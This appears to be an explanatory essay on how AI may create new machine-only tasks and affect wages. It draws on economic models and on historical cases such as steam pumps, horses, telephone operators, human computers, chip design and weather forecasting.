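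Brynjolfsson also considers imitation unambitious. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek myth, had built machines 3,500 years ago that did all his fellow Greeks' work, from herding sheep to weaving tunics. The Greeks could have lived in leisure, but their health and standard of living would still have been far below ours. Making existing goods such as clay pots free has limited value, and most of the value created since then has come from goods that did not exist at the time.

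A diagram in Brynjolfsson's essay illustrates this with three regions. The smallest contains the human tasks that machines could automate, a larger one contains everything humans can do, and the largest contains new tasks that humans can do with the help of machines. The sizes reflect his argument rather than measurements, since nobody knows how many new tasks there could be.

The diagram also leaves out tasks that machines do almost entirely alone, such as choosing which particle collisions to record. A new task supports wages only if somebody has to pay a person to help with it. If the company in our example needs one employee for a week to supervise the reading of a million reports, very little of the $450,000 goes to workers. Machine-only work doesn't take anyone's job directly, but it may not give workers the bargaining power that Brynjolfsson wants to preserve.

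He thinks that researchers, managers and governments all favour automation too much. Researchers can be sure that a task people already do is possible and useful, whereas a new task may be neither. Managers find it easier to replace workers one task at a time than to redesign a business, as Amazon did when it went far beyond replacing a bookshop's cashiers with robots. The US tax code adds to the bias, because in 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains.

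Agrawal and colleagues doubt that steering researchers away from automation would help, because a machine that replaces one worker may create an opportunity for another. Taxi drivers in London used to study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Phone maps made this knowledge free. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but almost anyone with a car could now do similar work. The US had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times as many people now drive for Uber.

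In their model, a job consists of two tasks, and total output is that of the task with less done:

Y = min{y₁, y₂}.

Suppose a job consists of finding the way, which takes a rare skill, and driving, which anyone can do. One worker in three has the skill and earns 1 a day doing both tasks, while the other two each earn 0.8 working for themselves. If an AI finds the way, each worker can drive all day and complete twice as many trips. Suppose splitting the job between worker and machine wastes 30% of this output, and the AI costs 30% of what remains. Each worker then earns 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.98, so the skilled worker loses 0.02 and each of the others gains 0.18.

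If all the workers already had the skill and earned 1, the same AI would lower everyone's pay to 0.98, as in the Turing Trap. The model also assumes that a person must still do the second task, but a self-driving car would remove that opportunity too.

Agrawal and colleagues also point out that new abilities can increase inequality. Computers and the internet did things no person could do, but they mainly helped educated workers who were already well paid, while computers replaced many clerks and bookkeepers. This is a serious problem for Brynjolfsson's hope that new tasks will spread the benefits widely. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their own, more hopeful examples may not be typical, and that the owners of AI may have enough market power to keep most of the gains.

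### Who does the new tasks?

Economists often assume that new tasks go to people. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo arrange tasks in a line from old to new, with machines doing the older ones and people doing the rest. Automation moves the boundary towards the newer tasks, while innovation adds new tasks and the oldest ones disappear. People get the new tasks because Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that the newer a task is, the more productive people are at it relative to machines.

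This was a reasonable assumption because, before modern AI, programmers usually had to specify every step and exception in advance, as Autor and Thompson explain in *Beyond Job Displacement*. Nobody had yet worked out such rules for a new task, so people had to do it first. About 60% of US employment in 2018 was in specialties that had not existed in 1940. But this figure counts only the new tasks that people got, so it doesn't show what share of all new tasks went to machines.

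Modern AI also weakens the original reason, because it can learn from examples without anyone writing down the rules. The assumption is false for a machine-only task, since people cannot do it no matter how new it is.

Suppose an economy has ten tasks with equal spending on each, and people do six of them, so 60% of spending goes to labour. A new task then replaces the oldest one, which a machine did. Labour's share rises to 70% if people do the new task and stays at 60% if a machine does. When machines later take over another human task, the share falls to 60% in the first case and 50% in the second. If every new task went to machines, nothing in the model would offset the effect of automation on labour's share.

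Wages could still rise even as labour's share of the economy fell, because the economy would be larger. New machines can also create a need for people with new skills. Autor and Thompson note that aircraft crews and television actors did not exist until inventions made them necessary. They distinguish new work, which makes a scarce human skill valuable, from more of the same work. They also warn that workers who lose their jobs rarely get the new ones. They are highly confident that most adults will still have jobs in 2030 that are not fundamentally different from today's, but less certain about 2040.

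### The slowest step

Some of the demand for people comes from steps that machines have not sped up. The economist Charles Jones calls such steps weak links, because a process with one very slow step stays slow even if every other step becomes instantaneous. The same arithmetic, known as Amdahl's law, limits what extra copies of a machine can achieve.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides software development into deciding what to build, writing the code and delivering a product that somebody can vouch for. He estimates that coding was only about a third of the work before AI. If a project takes 30 days, 10 of them for coding, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the project still takes 20 + 10/2.8 ≈ 23.6 days. A team could then finish about 27% more projects a year, and at most 50% more even if coding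 were instant.

*AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports a similar pattern in real data. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180%, or 2.8 times the previous level, while software releases rose by only 30%. The close match with the calculation is partly luck, because the one-third figure is a rough estimate and more coding activity doesn't necessarily mean faster coding. Developers may also have put more code into each release.

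Downloads did not rise in proportion. The additional programs may have been less useful, or users may have had no more time to look for new ones. A producer that removes one weak link may still be held back by another, its customers' limited attention.

Weak links, such as slow human steps, limit some machine-only tasks more than others. A particle detector's trigger does its whole task in a few millionths of a second, so no human step slows it down. AlphaFold can predict millions of protein structures, but a drug company still has to run experiments and trials before it can sell a drug. The value of the predictions therefore depends partly on how many of them laboratories can use.

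### What is left for people to do?

People who do the slow steps may earn more when machines speed up the other steps. In Garicano's model, their pay depends on whether computing power is scarce and whether the AI is autonomous, that is, able to attempt a task without any human action.

| Computing power | Is the AI autonomous? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Yes | People earn money by saving computing power or solving problems the AI cannot |
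| Plentiful | Yes | Owners of the available tasks get most of the income, and people who know less than the AI lose their jobs |
| Plentiful | No | Everyone has work, labour gets all the income and wages become more equal |

With autonomous AI, the result depends on how much it costs to package a problem. Suppose a solved problem is worth 1 and an AI solves 60% of the problems it attempts, so each attempt is worth 0.6. If packaging costs 0.2, businesses will keep creating new tasks until computing power becomes scarce and its price rises to 0.4. People's time then has some value because it can replace computing. If packaging costs 0.7, nobody creates new tasks, and machines take over the existing ones. Garicano shows that wages stay above zero in the first case, but does not show that they would be enough to live on.

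He uses radiology to illustrate why autonomy matters. By 2017 AI models could outperform radiologists on some benchmarks, yet demand for radiologists and their pay have since reached record highs. A person stays involved in each case because cases vary and somebody has to accept legal responsibility.

*AI as Normal Technology* gives unreliability as another reason to keep people involved. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points. An AI that succeeds on 70% of tasks might always handle the same 70%, or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. A business can safely automate with the first kind of AI but not the second.

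Narayanan expects people to work more like crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting, and to spend more time evaluating results. This may work less well with billions of results to evaluate. Anthropic already relies on automatic systems for nearly all the supervision of its agents, so this kind of evaluation has largely become a machine-only task, although people still choose the standards.

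Some people will pay for human work even when a machine does it better. Chess has become more popular since computers overtook the world champion, because spectators want to watch people compete. Many think that only a person should sentence a defendant, however accurate a machine might be. Such preferences can't give people a task that no person can do, but they can preserve related jobs. For example, a patient may want a doctor to explain a diagnosis that only a machine could have made.

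Comparative advantage may also leave ordinary work for people, especially if machine-only tasks take up many of the available machine hours.

### When more ability is worth less

A person may also be worth hiring because they cannot do certain things. Grace (2026) argues in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?* that limits can be useful whenever one has to deal with or trust somebody else.

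Being unable to give way can help in bargaining. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $1,000 for a machine part, and the seller would accept $600. If the seller's agent is free to accept any offer, they might settle for $800. If the buyer knows the agent has no authority to go below $900, the buyer must pay $900 or leave. But with that limit, the seller loses the sale if the buyer's maximum turns out to be $850.

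Grace gives similar reasons to prefer a trustworthy but limited worker. Most people cannot fully control their faces, so others can often tell what they feel. Someone who has been kind for five years would struggle to become a very different person, while a machine might switch personalities at once. An accountant who doesn't know how to hack a client's bank account may be a safer choice than a brilliant AI that does. If the AI saves the client $20,000 a year but has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a $30 million loss, the expected loss is $30,000 a year, which is more than it saves.

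This is a reason to restrict machines as well as to hire people. A developer could remove the AI accountant's access to anything except the ledgers. Software can also have some limits that people can't, such as forgetting a secret invention after inspecting it. The other party has to be able to verify such a limit, which may be difficult with a complicated system. People's limits are familiar and need little proof.

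### Why lists of human jobs miss new work

Many studies of AI and employment start with a list of the tasks people do at work and assess which ones a machine could take over. Brynjolfsson and two co-authors did this for 950 occupations and found that machine learning could do at least some tasks in most of them, but could not do all the tasks in any. This method is useful for judging which workers might lose part of their jobs, but it leaves out work that nobody has ever been hired to do, such as reading a million reports.

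Suppose a list contains 1,000 human tasks and machines can do 300 of them, or 30%. If machines begin to do 500 tasks that were never on the list, the figure is still 30%. If officials then add 100 new human tasks that machines can't do, it falls to about 27%, even though machines can now do 800 tasks instead of 300.

Updating the list more often would help only with new human work. Autor and Thompson report that US statistical agencies did not recognise web designers before 1990 or data scientists before 2018. Those occupations eventually entered the statistics because people held the jobs. A machine-only task may never have a job title, although an occupation sometimes develops around it.

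AI benchmarks often have the same limitation. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on realistic tasks from many occupations. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), models matched human experts on it soon after its release, but the economic effects remained small. Epoch AI attributes this gap to the neat, self-contained tasks that automatic grading requires.

A member of its staff therefore tried to get AI to do three parts of his own job, including copying a finished article to two websites. None of the results was good enough to use. He expects that when AI can do such tasks, he will move on to whatever it still does badly. His test is more realistic than a benchmark, but it could cover only tasks that a person already did.

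Cunningham suggests testing whether models can produce something new, such as a solution to an open mathematical problem or a record in optimisation. These tests can reveal abilities beyond the human range, but he notes that their results are harder to interpret because each record raises the standard for the next attempt. They also don't show whether anyone would pay for what the models produce.

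To find new machine niches, statisticians would have to start with what machines produce and what it costs, as Nordhaus did with light. They could count web pages indexed, protein structures predicted or reports read, and track the price of each. Even a complete count would leave the value uncertain, because a million reports at $0.05 each add $50,000 to sales whether the buyer would have paid $0.06 or $0.50 per report.

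## What happened when earlier machines passed human or animal limits?

Statisticians tend to miss machine work while it is new, but historians can study it later. Steam engines replaced horses in pumping water out of mines, and motor engines later replaced horses on roads and farms. Automatic exchanges replaced telephone operators, electronic computers replaced people who did calculations for a living, and design software replaced people who drew computer chips by hand. The surviving records document what the machines produced much better than what became of the workers.

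### Steam pumps in mines

Miners who dig below the water table have to remove water as fast as it seeps in. Around 1700, many British coal mines used horses, which walked in circles to turn the machinery that raised the water. Others used a waterwheel or a drainage tunnel. Lifting each gallon from a mine twice as deep takes twice the work, and deeper mines usually let in more water.

Horses also need rest. In *The Miner's Friend* (1702), the engineer Thomas Savery wrote that a mine had to keep ten or twelve horses to have two at work all the time. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen installed the first successful steam pump near Dudley. According to an engraving from 1719, it made 12 strokes a minute and raised 10 gallons of water 153 feet with each. At about 10 pounds a gallon, it did 12 × 100 × 153 = 183,600 foot-pounds a minute. James Watt later set one horsepower at 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, so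 the engine did the work of five to six horses. By Savery's ratio, a mine would have had to keep about 30 horses to match it.

An owner could buy 30 horses, so at first the engine did a job that horses could also do at a higher price. That changed as mines got deeper. Dolcoath, a Cornish copper and tin mine, was about 3,000 feet deep by the early twentieth century. Lifting even the Dudley engine's modest flow of water from that depth would have taken nearly 600 horses.

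The change was slow because early engines wasted most of their fuel. They spread first at coal mines, which could burn coal too poor to sell. In 1769 the engineer John Smeaton tested 15 engines near Newcastle and found that a bushel of coal was enough to lift 5.6 million pounds of water one foot. In an 1835 trial, an engine at a Cornish copper mine got about 20 times as much work from a bushel.

The historian Michael Flinn estimated that Britain produced about 3 million tons of coal in 1700, 15 million in 1800 and 30 million in 1830. By 1913 output was 287 million tons. Canals, railways and better ventilation also contributed, so the share of growth due to pumps is unknown, but much of the coal lay where mines would have flooded without pumps.

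Few records mention the people who drove the pumping horses, but mining as a whole employed far more people and animals than before. In 1913 British coal mines had about 1.1 million workers and 70,000 horses and ponies, most of which hauled coal underground. The work was dangerous, and accidents killed more than a thousand people a year.

### Engines and working horses

A horse can sustain roughly one horsepower for part of the day and must be fed even when idle. Trains were faster and stronger than horses from the 1830s on, but they increased the demand for horses because passengers and goods still had to get to and from the station. The economic historian Gregory Clark writes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below 2 million by 1924.

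Unlike earlier machines, cars, trucks and tractors could also do the short trips and the field work. The US Department of Agriculture counted more than 26 million horses and mules on farms in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. The number of tractors grew from about 1,000 in 1910 to 4.7 million in 1960.

Clark points out that there was always some price at which people would have kept using all these horses, but it would not have paid for their feed. Suppose a horse costs $100 a year to keep and a truck can do its work for $60. Nobody will pay more than $60 for the horse's work, so the owner loses at least $40 a year by keeping it. Comparative advantage ensures that a horse could still do something useful, but not that the work is worth as much as the horse's food. In 1915 American farmers used about 90 million acres, around a quarter of their harvested cropland, to grow feed for horses and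 mules. As the animals disappeared, farmers could use this land to grow food for people.

Owners sold many horses for slaughter, but much of the decline in numbers could have come from breeding fewer foals, since the American total fell by only about 5% a year on average between 1915 and 1960. The counts don't show how the horses died.

Motor vehicles made far more travel possible than horses had. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2019. If a horse pulls a carriage 20 miles a day on 300 days a year, it covers 6,000 miles, so the same distance would take 550 million horses, about 20 times as many as the country ever had. Machines also made new kinds of travel possible, such as flying across the Atlantic.

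People who worked with horses had a better chance of finding work in the new industry than the horses did. Many drivers could learn to drive a truck, and the American truck drivers' union is still called the Teamsters, after the drivers of horse teams. Blacksmiths, harness makers and stable hands had skills that were harder to transfer to trucking, and there is little systematic evidence on what happened to them.

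### Telephone exchanges

Early telephone operators connected callers by plugging cables into a switchboard. A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about 50 million for a large exchange of 10,000 subscribers and about 5 billion for 100,000 subscribers. As networks grew, calls had to pass through more operators, so each call took more labour.

An automatic exchange let callers connect themselves. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until the two lines met. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, date the invention of the automatic exchange to 1889. AT&T, which dominated the US telephone industry, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and did not finish converting its network until 1978.

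Converting an exchange to automatic switching took only a few minutes, but it needed two or three years of preparation. AT&T's local companies had to get approval from regulators, hand out new telephones, renumber their subscribers and print new directories. Feigenbaum and Gross think the task was hard to automate because almost everything else AT&T did, including its billing and its choice of equipment, had developed around operators. At first, automatic switching paid off only in large markets, because small towns hardly had the problem of too many possible connections.

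In 1920 about 2% of working women in the US were telephone operators. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that adopted mechanical switching at different times with cities that had not adopted it by 1940. It focuses on cities with up to 100,000 people, which usually converted all their telephones at once. The number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 50% to 80% right after the change.

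Women usually changed their names when they married, which makes them hard to follow from one census to the next. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists had put online to track them. They compared operators with neighbours of similar age and background who had other jobs. Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among the women who still worked, former operators were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation. These effects would probably have been larger if turnover had not already been so high, with as many as 40% of operators leaving each year, often to marry.

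A US government report from 1933 followed 78 women who had lost operator jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work elsewhere, such as in shops and offices. Many had been unemployed in between and then earned less than before.

Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. They were as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts, but more of them became secretaries, typists or waitresses.

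Dialling led to little new activity at first, since people mostly used it for the same local calls that operators had connected. New uses came decades later, when computers began to exchange data over telephone lines. Today a large internet router can forward hundreds of millions of packets a second, which no number of operators could do. But routers use digital electronics, so automatic telephone exchanges account for only part of this advance.

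### Richardson's hall of human computers

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson wanted to employ tens of thousands of them to forecast the weather.

Forecasters at the time relied on experience and simple rules. At the British Meteorological Office, they looked for an old weather map that resembled the current one and expected the weather to develop in the same way. Richardson (1922), in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, proposed to calculate the weather from the laws of physics instead. His method divides the atmosphere into columns of air on a grid. For each column, a computer works out how the wind, pressure and other quantities change over the next few hours, given their present values there and in the neighbouring columns. The results become the starting point for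 the next step.

Richardson imagined a round hall like a theatre, with a map of the world painted on its walls. Each human computer would work on one equation, or part of one, for the region where they sat, and small illuminated signs would show the results to their neighbours. A supervisor on a tall pillar in the middle would shine a rosy light on regions that were ahead and a blue light on those that were behind.

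Richardson thought that 32 people could keep pace with the weather in one pair of columns, and that 2,000 pairs would be enough because tropical weather changes so little, so the hall would need 32 × 2,000 = 64,000 people. Lynch (1993), in *Richardson's Forecast-factory*, argues that Richardson accidentally counted only one hemisphere. The whole globe has 6,400 pairs of columns, and covering all of them would take 204,800 people just to keep pace with the weather. Working five times as fast would take more than a million.

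Richardson tried the method himself while he was an ambulance driver in France during the First World War. From measurements taken on 20 May 1910, he calculated how the pressure and wind would change over six hours at two points in central Europe. He wrote that this took him "the best part of six weeks". Lynch estimates it took about 960 hours, probably spread over two years.

The calculated pressure at a point in Bavaria rose by 145 millibars, about a seventh of normal air pressure, in six hours, while the barometer stayed nearly steady, according to American Scientist.

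The equations were sound, but the starting data contained large, fast waves that have little to do with the weather. Lynch's later book chapter, also called *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, compares this to predicting the tide from a single ocean wave. If the water is rising by 1 metre a second as a wave passes, assuming that it will keep rising at that rate for six hours gives a predicted tide of 21.6 kilometres. When Lynch removed the fast waves from Richardson's data and repeated the calculation on a computer, the predicted change fell to less than 1 millibar.

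Richardson's time steps were also too long, so cleaner data alone would not have made the hall work. Errors stay small only if a fast wave crosses no more than about one grid square per step. These waves travel at about 300 metres a second, so they cross a 200-kilometre square in about 11 minutes. Cutting the steps from three hours to 11 minutes would have meant about 16 times as many steps, and the hall would have needed roughly 3.3 million people just to keep pace with the weather.

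### The first computer forecasts

In the spring of 1950, a team of meteorologists made the first computer forecasts on ENIAC, a 30-ton machine that the US Army had built to calculate the paths of artillery shells. *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* (Charney, Fjørtoft and von Neumann, 1950) explains how the team avoided Richardson's problem by using a much simpler equation, which treats the atmosphere as a single layer and has no fast waves among its solutions. This let them take time steps of up to three hours. Their grid points were 736 kilometres apart and covered only part of the Northern Hemisphere.

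The team made four 24-hour forecasts for days in early 1949, so that they could compare them with the weather that had actually occurred. Charney and colleagues called one of them "uniformly poor" and found that most areas of low pressure moved too slowly. Lynch (2008), in *The ENIAC Forecasts*, reran the method with modern reconstructions of the 1949 weather and compared the forecasts with the assumption that nothing would change. The table gives the typical error in the height at which air pressure falls to 500 millibars, roughly 5.5 kilometres up, and a score for errors in the slope of the 500-millibar surface, which largely determines the wind. Lower numbers are better.

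| Start of forecast | Height error: forecast | Height error: no change | Slope score: forecast | Slope score: no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | 113 m | 95 m | 61 | 62 |
| 30 January | 99 m | 115 m | 46 | 63 |
| 31 January | 93 m | 89 m | 46 | 58 |
| 13 February | 82 m | 81 m | 39 | 50 |

The forecasts of height beat the assumption of no change only once, but the forecasts of slope beat it in all four cases, three of them clearly. Richardson asked his wife Dorothy to judge the published maps by eye, and she thought the forecasts were slightly better on average than assuming no change. He congratulated the team on "an enormous scientific advance" over his own attempt.

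ENIAC took about 24 hours to produce each forecast, so it only just kept pace with the weather. The team spent much of this time sorting punched cards and feeding them back into the machine, because it could store only about ten numbers while it worked. The four forecasts required about 100,000 cards and a million multiplications and divisions.

People could have computed the simplified forecast by hand, but it would have been expensive and too late to be useful. Von Neumann estimated that the ENIAC calculations would have taken one person five years. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 10,000 hours, or 2,500 for each of the four forecasts. If they could have divided the work perfectly, about 300 people working in three shifts could have finished a forecast in a day. A workforce of that size was possible, since a US government project in New York had employed about 450 human computers in the late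 1930s.

By 1952 the team could make the same forecast in five minutes on von Neumann's computer at Princeton. Lynch's version of the main calculation took about 0.03 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

Forecasters also used the extra speed to run far more detailed models. The main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has used grid points about 9 kilometres apart since 2016. It has about 6.6 million columns with 137 levels each, compared with 6,400 pairs of columns and five levels in Richardson's scheme. Its time steps are 7.5 minutes long. If each level in each column took as much work as in his scheme, keeping pace with the weather would take about 140 billion people.

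### From poor forecasts to good ones

Fast computers did not immediately produce useful forecasts. The US began a regular service in 1955 on an IBM 701, according to *Computers Meet Weather Forecasting*. Sweden had started a few months earlier. *The decade the forecast got good* (2026) quotes an official American history that calls the early results "very disappointing and not usable by forecasters". The more realistic models, which had several layers, did so badly that the service went back to a single-layer model for a while. Even on the faster IBM 704, which arrived in 1957, a 24-hour forecast for the Northern Hemisphere took most of the working day to compute.

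Progress since then has been slow but steady. In *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (2015), Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet estimate that forecasts three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast is about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years earlier. In *Advances in weather prediction* (2019), Alley, Emanuel and Zhang write that a five-day forecast had become as accurate as a one-day forecast was in 1980, and that useful forecasts reached nine or ten days ahead. Faster computers, better satellites and better ways of combining satellite measurements with the model all contributed. Small errors grow so quickly in the atmosphere that many meteorologists doubt anyone can forecast the details of the weather much more than two weeks ahead.

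Since 2022, machine-learning weather models have begun to beat physics-based ones on many measures. They learn how the atmosphere tends to change from decades of past weather data, without solving the equations of physics. In 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its GraphCast model was more accurate than ECMWF's main forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast length. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. ECMWF put its own machine-learning model into regular service in February 2025 and reported that it was up to 20% better than the physics-based model on some measures.

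These models still depend on physics-based ones. They learned mostly from reconstructions of past weather that a physics-based model had produced from scattered observations, and most start each forecast from a similar reconstruction of current conditions. They can also fail in the cases that matter most. In a 2025 comparison by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, ECMWF's physics-based model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than the leading machine-learning models, which tended to underestimate extremes beyond any in their training data.

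Nobody hired the 64,000 human computers Richardson imagined, so the machines that do their calculations did not take that work from anyone. But the machines did take over some work from forecasters, who no longer have to extrapolate weather maps by hand. Forecasters now interpret the results, correct for local conditions and decide when to issue warnings.

### What happened to the human computers?

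Electronic computers did replace people at other calculations. A firing table, which tells gunners how to aim, required calculating around 3,000 shell paths. A person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours for each path, so a table took about 60,000 hours, or 30 years of full-time work. ENIAC calculated a path in about 30 seconds and could have finished all 3,000 in about 25 hours.

Some human computers became programmers. *When Computers Were Women* (1999), by the historian Jennifer Light, describes how the army chose ENIAC's first six programmers from nearly 200 women who calculated firing tables. Klara von Neumann later trained five more people to program it, according to Smithsonian Magazine. At NASA's Langley research centre, Dorothy Vaughan, who had led a group of Black women computers, learned the programming language Fortran and taught it to her colleagues.

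These examples are easy to find because the women later became famous. Six out of 200 is a small share, and many of the others probably left paid work after the war or took ordinary office jobs. Nobody has followed a large sample of human computers from one census to the next, as Feigenbaum and Gross did with telephone operators, so we don't know how typical the successful careers were.

Electronic computers are now far faster than people at arithmetic. Von Neumann estimated that a million multiplications and divisions would take 10,000 hours of human computing, or 36 seconds each. At that rate, all 8 billion people alive today, working without stopping, could do about 220 million a second, which is fewer than a cheap phone can do.

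### Chips too large to draw

Computers could become so fast partly because they took over the design of their own parts. For Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, released in 1971, people drew the 2,300 transistors and the wires between them by hand. Technicians cut the enlarged pattern into sheets of red plastic film, and the factory photographed the sheets to shrink the pattern. Lines that touched or came too close together could ruin the chip, so people also checked the drawings by eye.

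Nvidia's Blackwell chip of 2024 has 208 billion transistors. One person drawing one transistor a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 1.7 million years to draw them all. Even that pace is optimistic, since it would have produced the 4004's layout in 38 hours, and that layout took months. At one error per million transistors, the Blackwell drawing would also contain 208,000 errors.

Software got round both limits in stages. In the 1970s, draughtsmen began to trace their drawings into computers, which could store copies and check the distances between lines. Carver Mead and Lynn Conway's textbook *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980) taught engineers simplified rules for building a chip from repeated blocks. By about 1990, engineers could write a description of what a digital circuit should do, and programs would translate it into standard parts, place them and connect them.

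Designing chips with software quickly outgrew drawing them by hand, because few people had ever drawn chips and nobody could have drawn the later ones that way. Many draughtsmen learned to use the software, and specialists still lay out some circuits, such as those that handle radio signals, largely by hand. But US employment statistics combine chip layout with other electronic drafting, so they don't show how many people lost their jobs or how many of the new jobs in chip design went to former draughtsmen rather than to engineers with different training.

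### Comparing the five cases

The dates in the table run roughly from the first practical machine to the point when machines did most of the work.

| | Mine pumps | Road and farm engines | Telephone exchanges | Electronic computers | Chip design software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of the living worker | Strength, need for rest | Strength, speed, daily feed | Time to connect calls in a large network | About half a minute per calculation | Slow drawing, frequent errors |
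| How the machine got round it | Steam drove pumps day and night | Engines used fuel mainly when working | Dial pulses moved switches | Circuits calculated electronically | Programs placed and checked standard parts |
| Work replaced | Pumping by horses | Haulage and ploughing by horses | Connecting local calls | Calculating tables by hand | Drawing layouts by hand |
| New activity | Mining at great depth | Mass motoring, flight | Little at first, data networks later | Weather models and most modern software | Chips with billions of transistors |
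| Time taken | 1712 to about 1800 | About 1900 to 1950 | 1919 to about 1940 in cities, 1978 everywhere | 1945 to about 1970 | 1971 to about 1990 |
| What became of the workers | More horses and people worked in mines | Horse numbers collapsed, many drivers changed vehicles | Older operators lost out, later cohorts found other jobs | Some became programmers | Many learned the software |

In computing and chip design, the new activity soon became far larger than the work it replaced. The same happened more slowly with mine pumps and motor engines. Telephone switching is the exception, at least for its first few decades, when it mainly did an existing job with fewer people. The new activity came later and depended on other inventions.

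Growth in the new activity did not determine how the old workers fared. Among the physical cases, motor transport grew the most relative to what it replaced, and the number of horses fell sharply. Pumping grew too, but the horses it replaced could haul coal instead, which no machine could yet do as cheaply underground. Telephone switching created little new activity for decades, yet young women found work because employers in other industries wanted secretaries and waitresses.

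The reason those employers wanted more young women is open to dispute. Feigenbaum and Gross think that businesses found new work for young women once the telephone companies stopped hiring so many. In support, they found that much of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. They found no sign that wages had dropped sharply, but wage data from the time are limited. Demand for office workers was also rising across the country, which may have made the adjustment easier. Young women seem to have had more trouble finding other work in cities that depended on manufacturing or where the Great Depression had left few jobs.

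## How well do the historical cases predict what AI will do?

People who look to the past for guidance about AI usually make four predictions: machines will first overtake people at tasks for which people are badly suited, machines will use different methods from people, lower costs will lead to new uses, and displaced workers will find other tasks. The table compares these predictions with the histories of mine pumps, road and farm engines, telephone exchanges, electronic computers and chip design software.

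| Prediction | Cases that support it | Cases that are unclear or against it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines win first where living workers are weak | All five | None |
| Machines use different methods | Pumps, engines, exchanges | Computers and chip software at first copied human procedures |
| Lower cost leads to new uses | Pumps, engines, computers, chip software | Exchanges, for several decades |
| Displaced workers find other tasks | Pumping horses, young women in telephone cities | Against: road and farm horses, older operators. Unknown: most human computers and draughtsmen |

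All five cases fit the prediction about weaknesses, but anyone who knows that a machine won can usually find a weakness in the loser. Identifying the weakness beforehand is harder, and even Moravec's paradox is a poor guide to which skill machines will gain next.

Whether computers used a different method from people depends on what counts as a method. ENIAC's circuits were nothing like a brain, but they did the same additions and multiplications that people had done with desk calculators. Language models also mix human and nonhuman traits, since they learn from human writing but produce text far faster than any writer.

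The prediction about new uses leaves out how long they take to appear, such as the decades between dial telephones and data networks.

The evidence about workers is the most limited. Only the telephone study followed a large sample of individuals from one job to the next, and the outcomes it found depended on the workers' age.

### How long did machines take to cross the human range?

Crossing time is how long machines take to go from beginner level to better than the best person. Some people still outperform machines during the crossing, so a longer one gives workers more time to adjust. AI Impacts, a research project, estimated crossing times for several games.

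| Game | Beginner level | Top human level | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Draughts | About 1956, by 1961 at the latest | 1994 | About 38 years, at least 33 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years |

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) starts its estimate at an Elo rating of about 800, typical of a beginner. A chart by Moravec puts a program at this level in 1957, but he does not appear to give a source. The end date is 2006, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated a program called Rybka at 2902. The highest human rating at the time was Kasparov's 2851, and even Carlsen's later record of 2882 is below Rybka's. AI Impacts did not use Deep Blue's win in 1997 as the end date because winning one match does not prove a player is stronger overall.

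The length of the crossing depends on these choices. Another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, which would lengthen the crossing to 56 years. Starting in 1957 and ending with Deep Blue would shorten it to 40 years. The Swedish ratings are also only roughly comparable with human ones, because the programs mostly played one another.

Chess programs improved at least as fast after they passed people as before. They gained about 2,100 rating points in the 49 years they took to cross the range of human performance, or 43 a year. They gained another 656 points in the next 14 years, or 47 a year, and by July 2020 the best program was rated 3558.

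*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1956, when Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated a program on television. According to one account, the program easily beat novices. In 1962 it beat a man whom IBM described as a former state champion, although he did not win the title until four years later. The paper dates the end of the crossing to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with Marion Tinsley, the best player, before illness forced him to withdraw. So Chinook had roughly equalled Tinsley but had not clearly passed him. AI Impacts found contradictions in its sources and calls the data somewhat unreliable.

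The start of the crossing in Go is even less certain. The first program dates from 1968, but early programs had no ratings because they did not play in tournaments. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses by a Go programmer and a Go website, which suggest that programs had passed beginners by 1987. The true date could be earlier, so 30 years is a minimum for the crossing.

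At the other end, AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. A version from October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasons that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke, the October version would win more than half. This assumes that an advantage over another program carries over to games against people. But AlphaGo won all three of its games against Ke, so the conclusion is probably correct.

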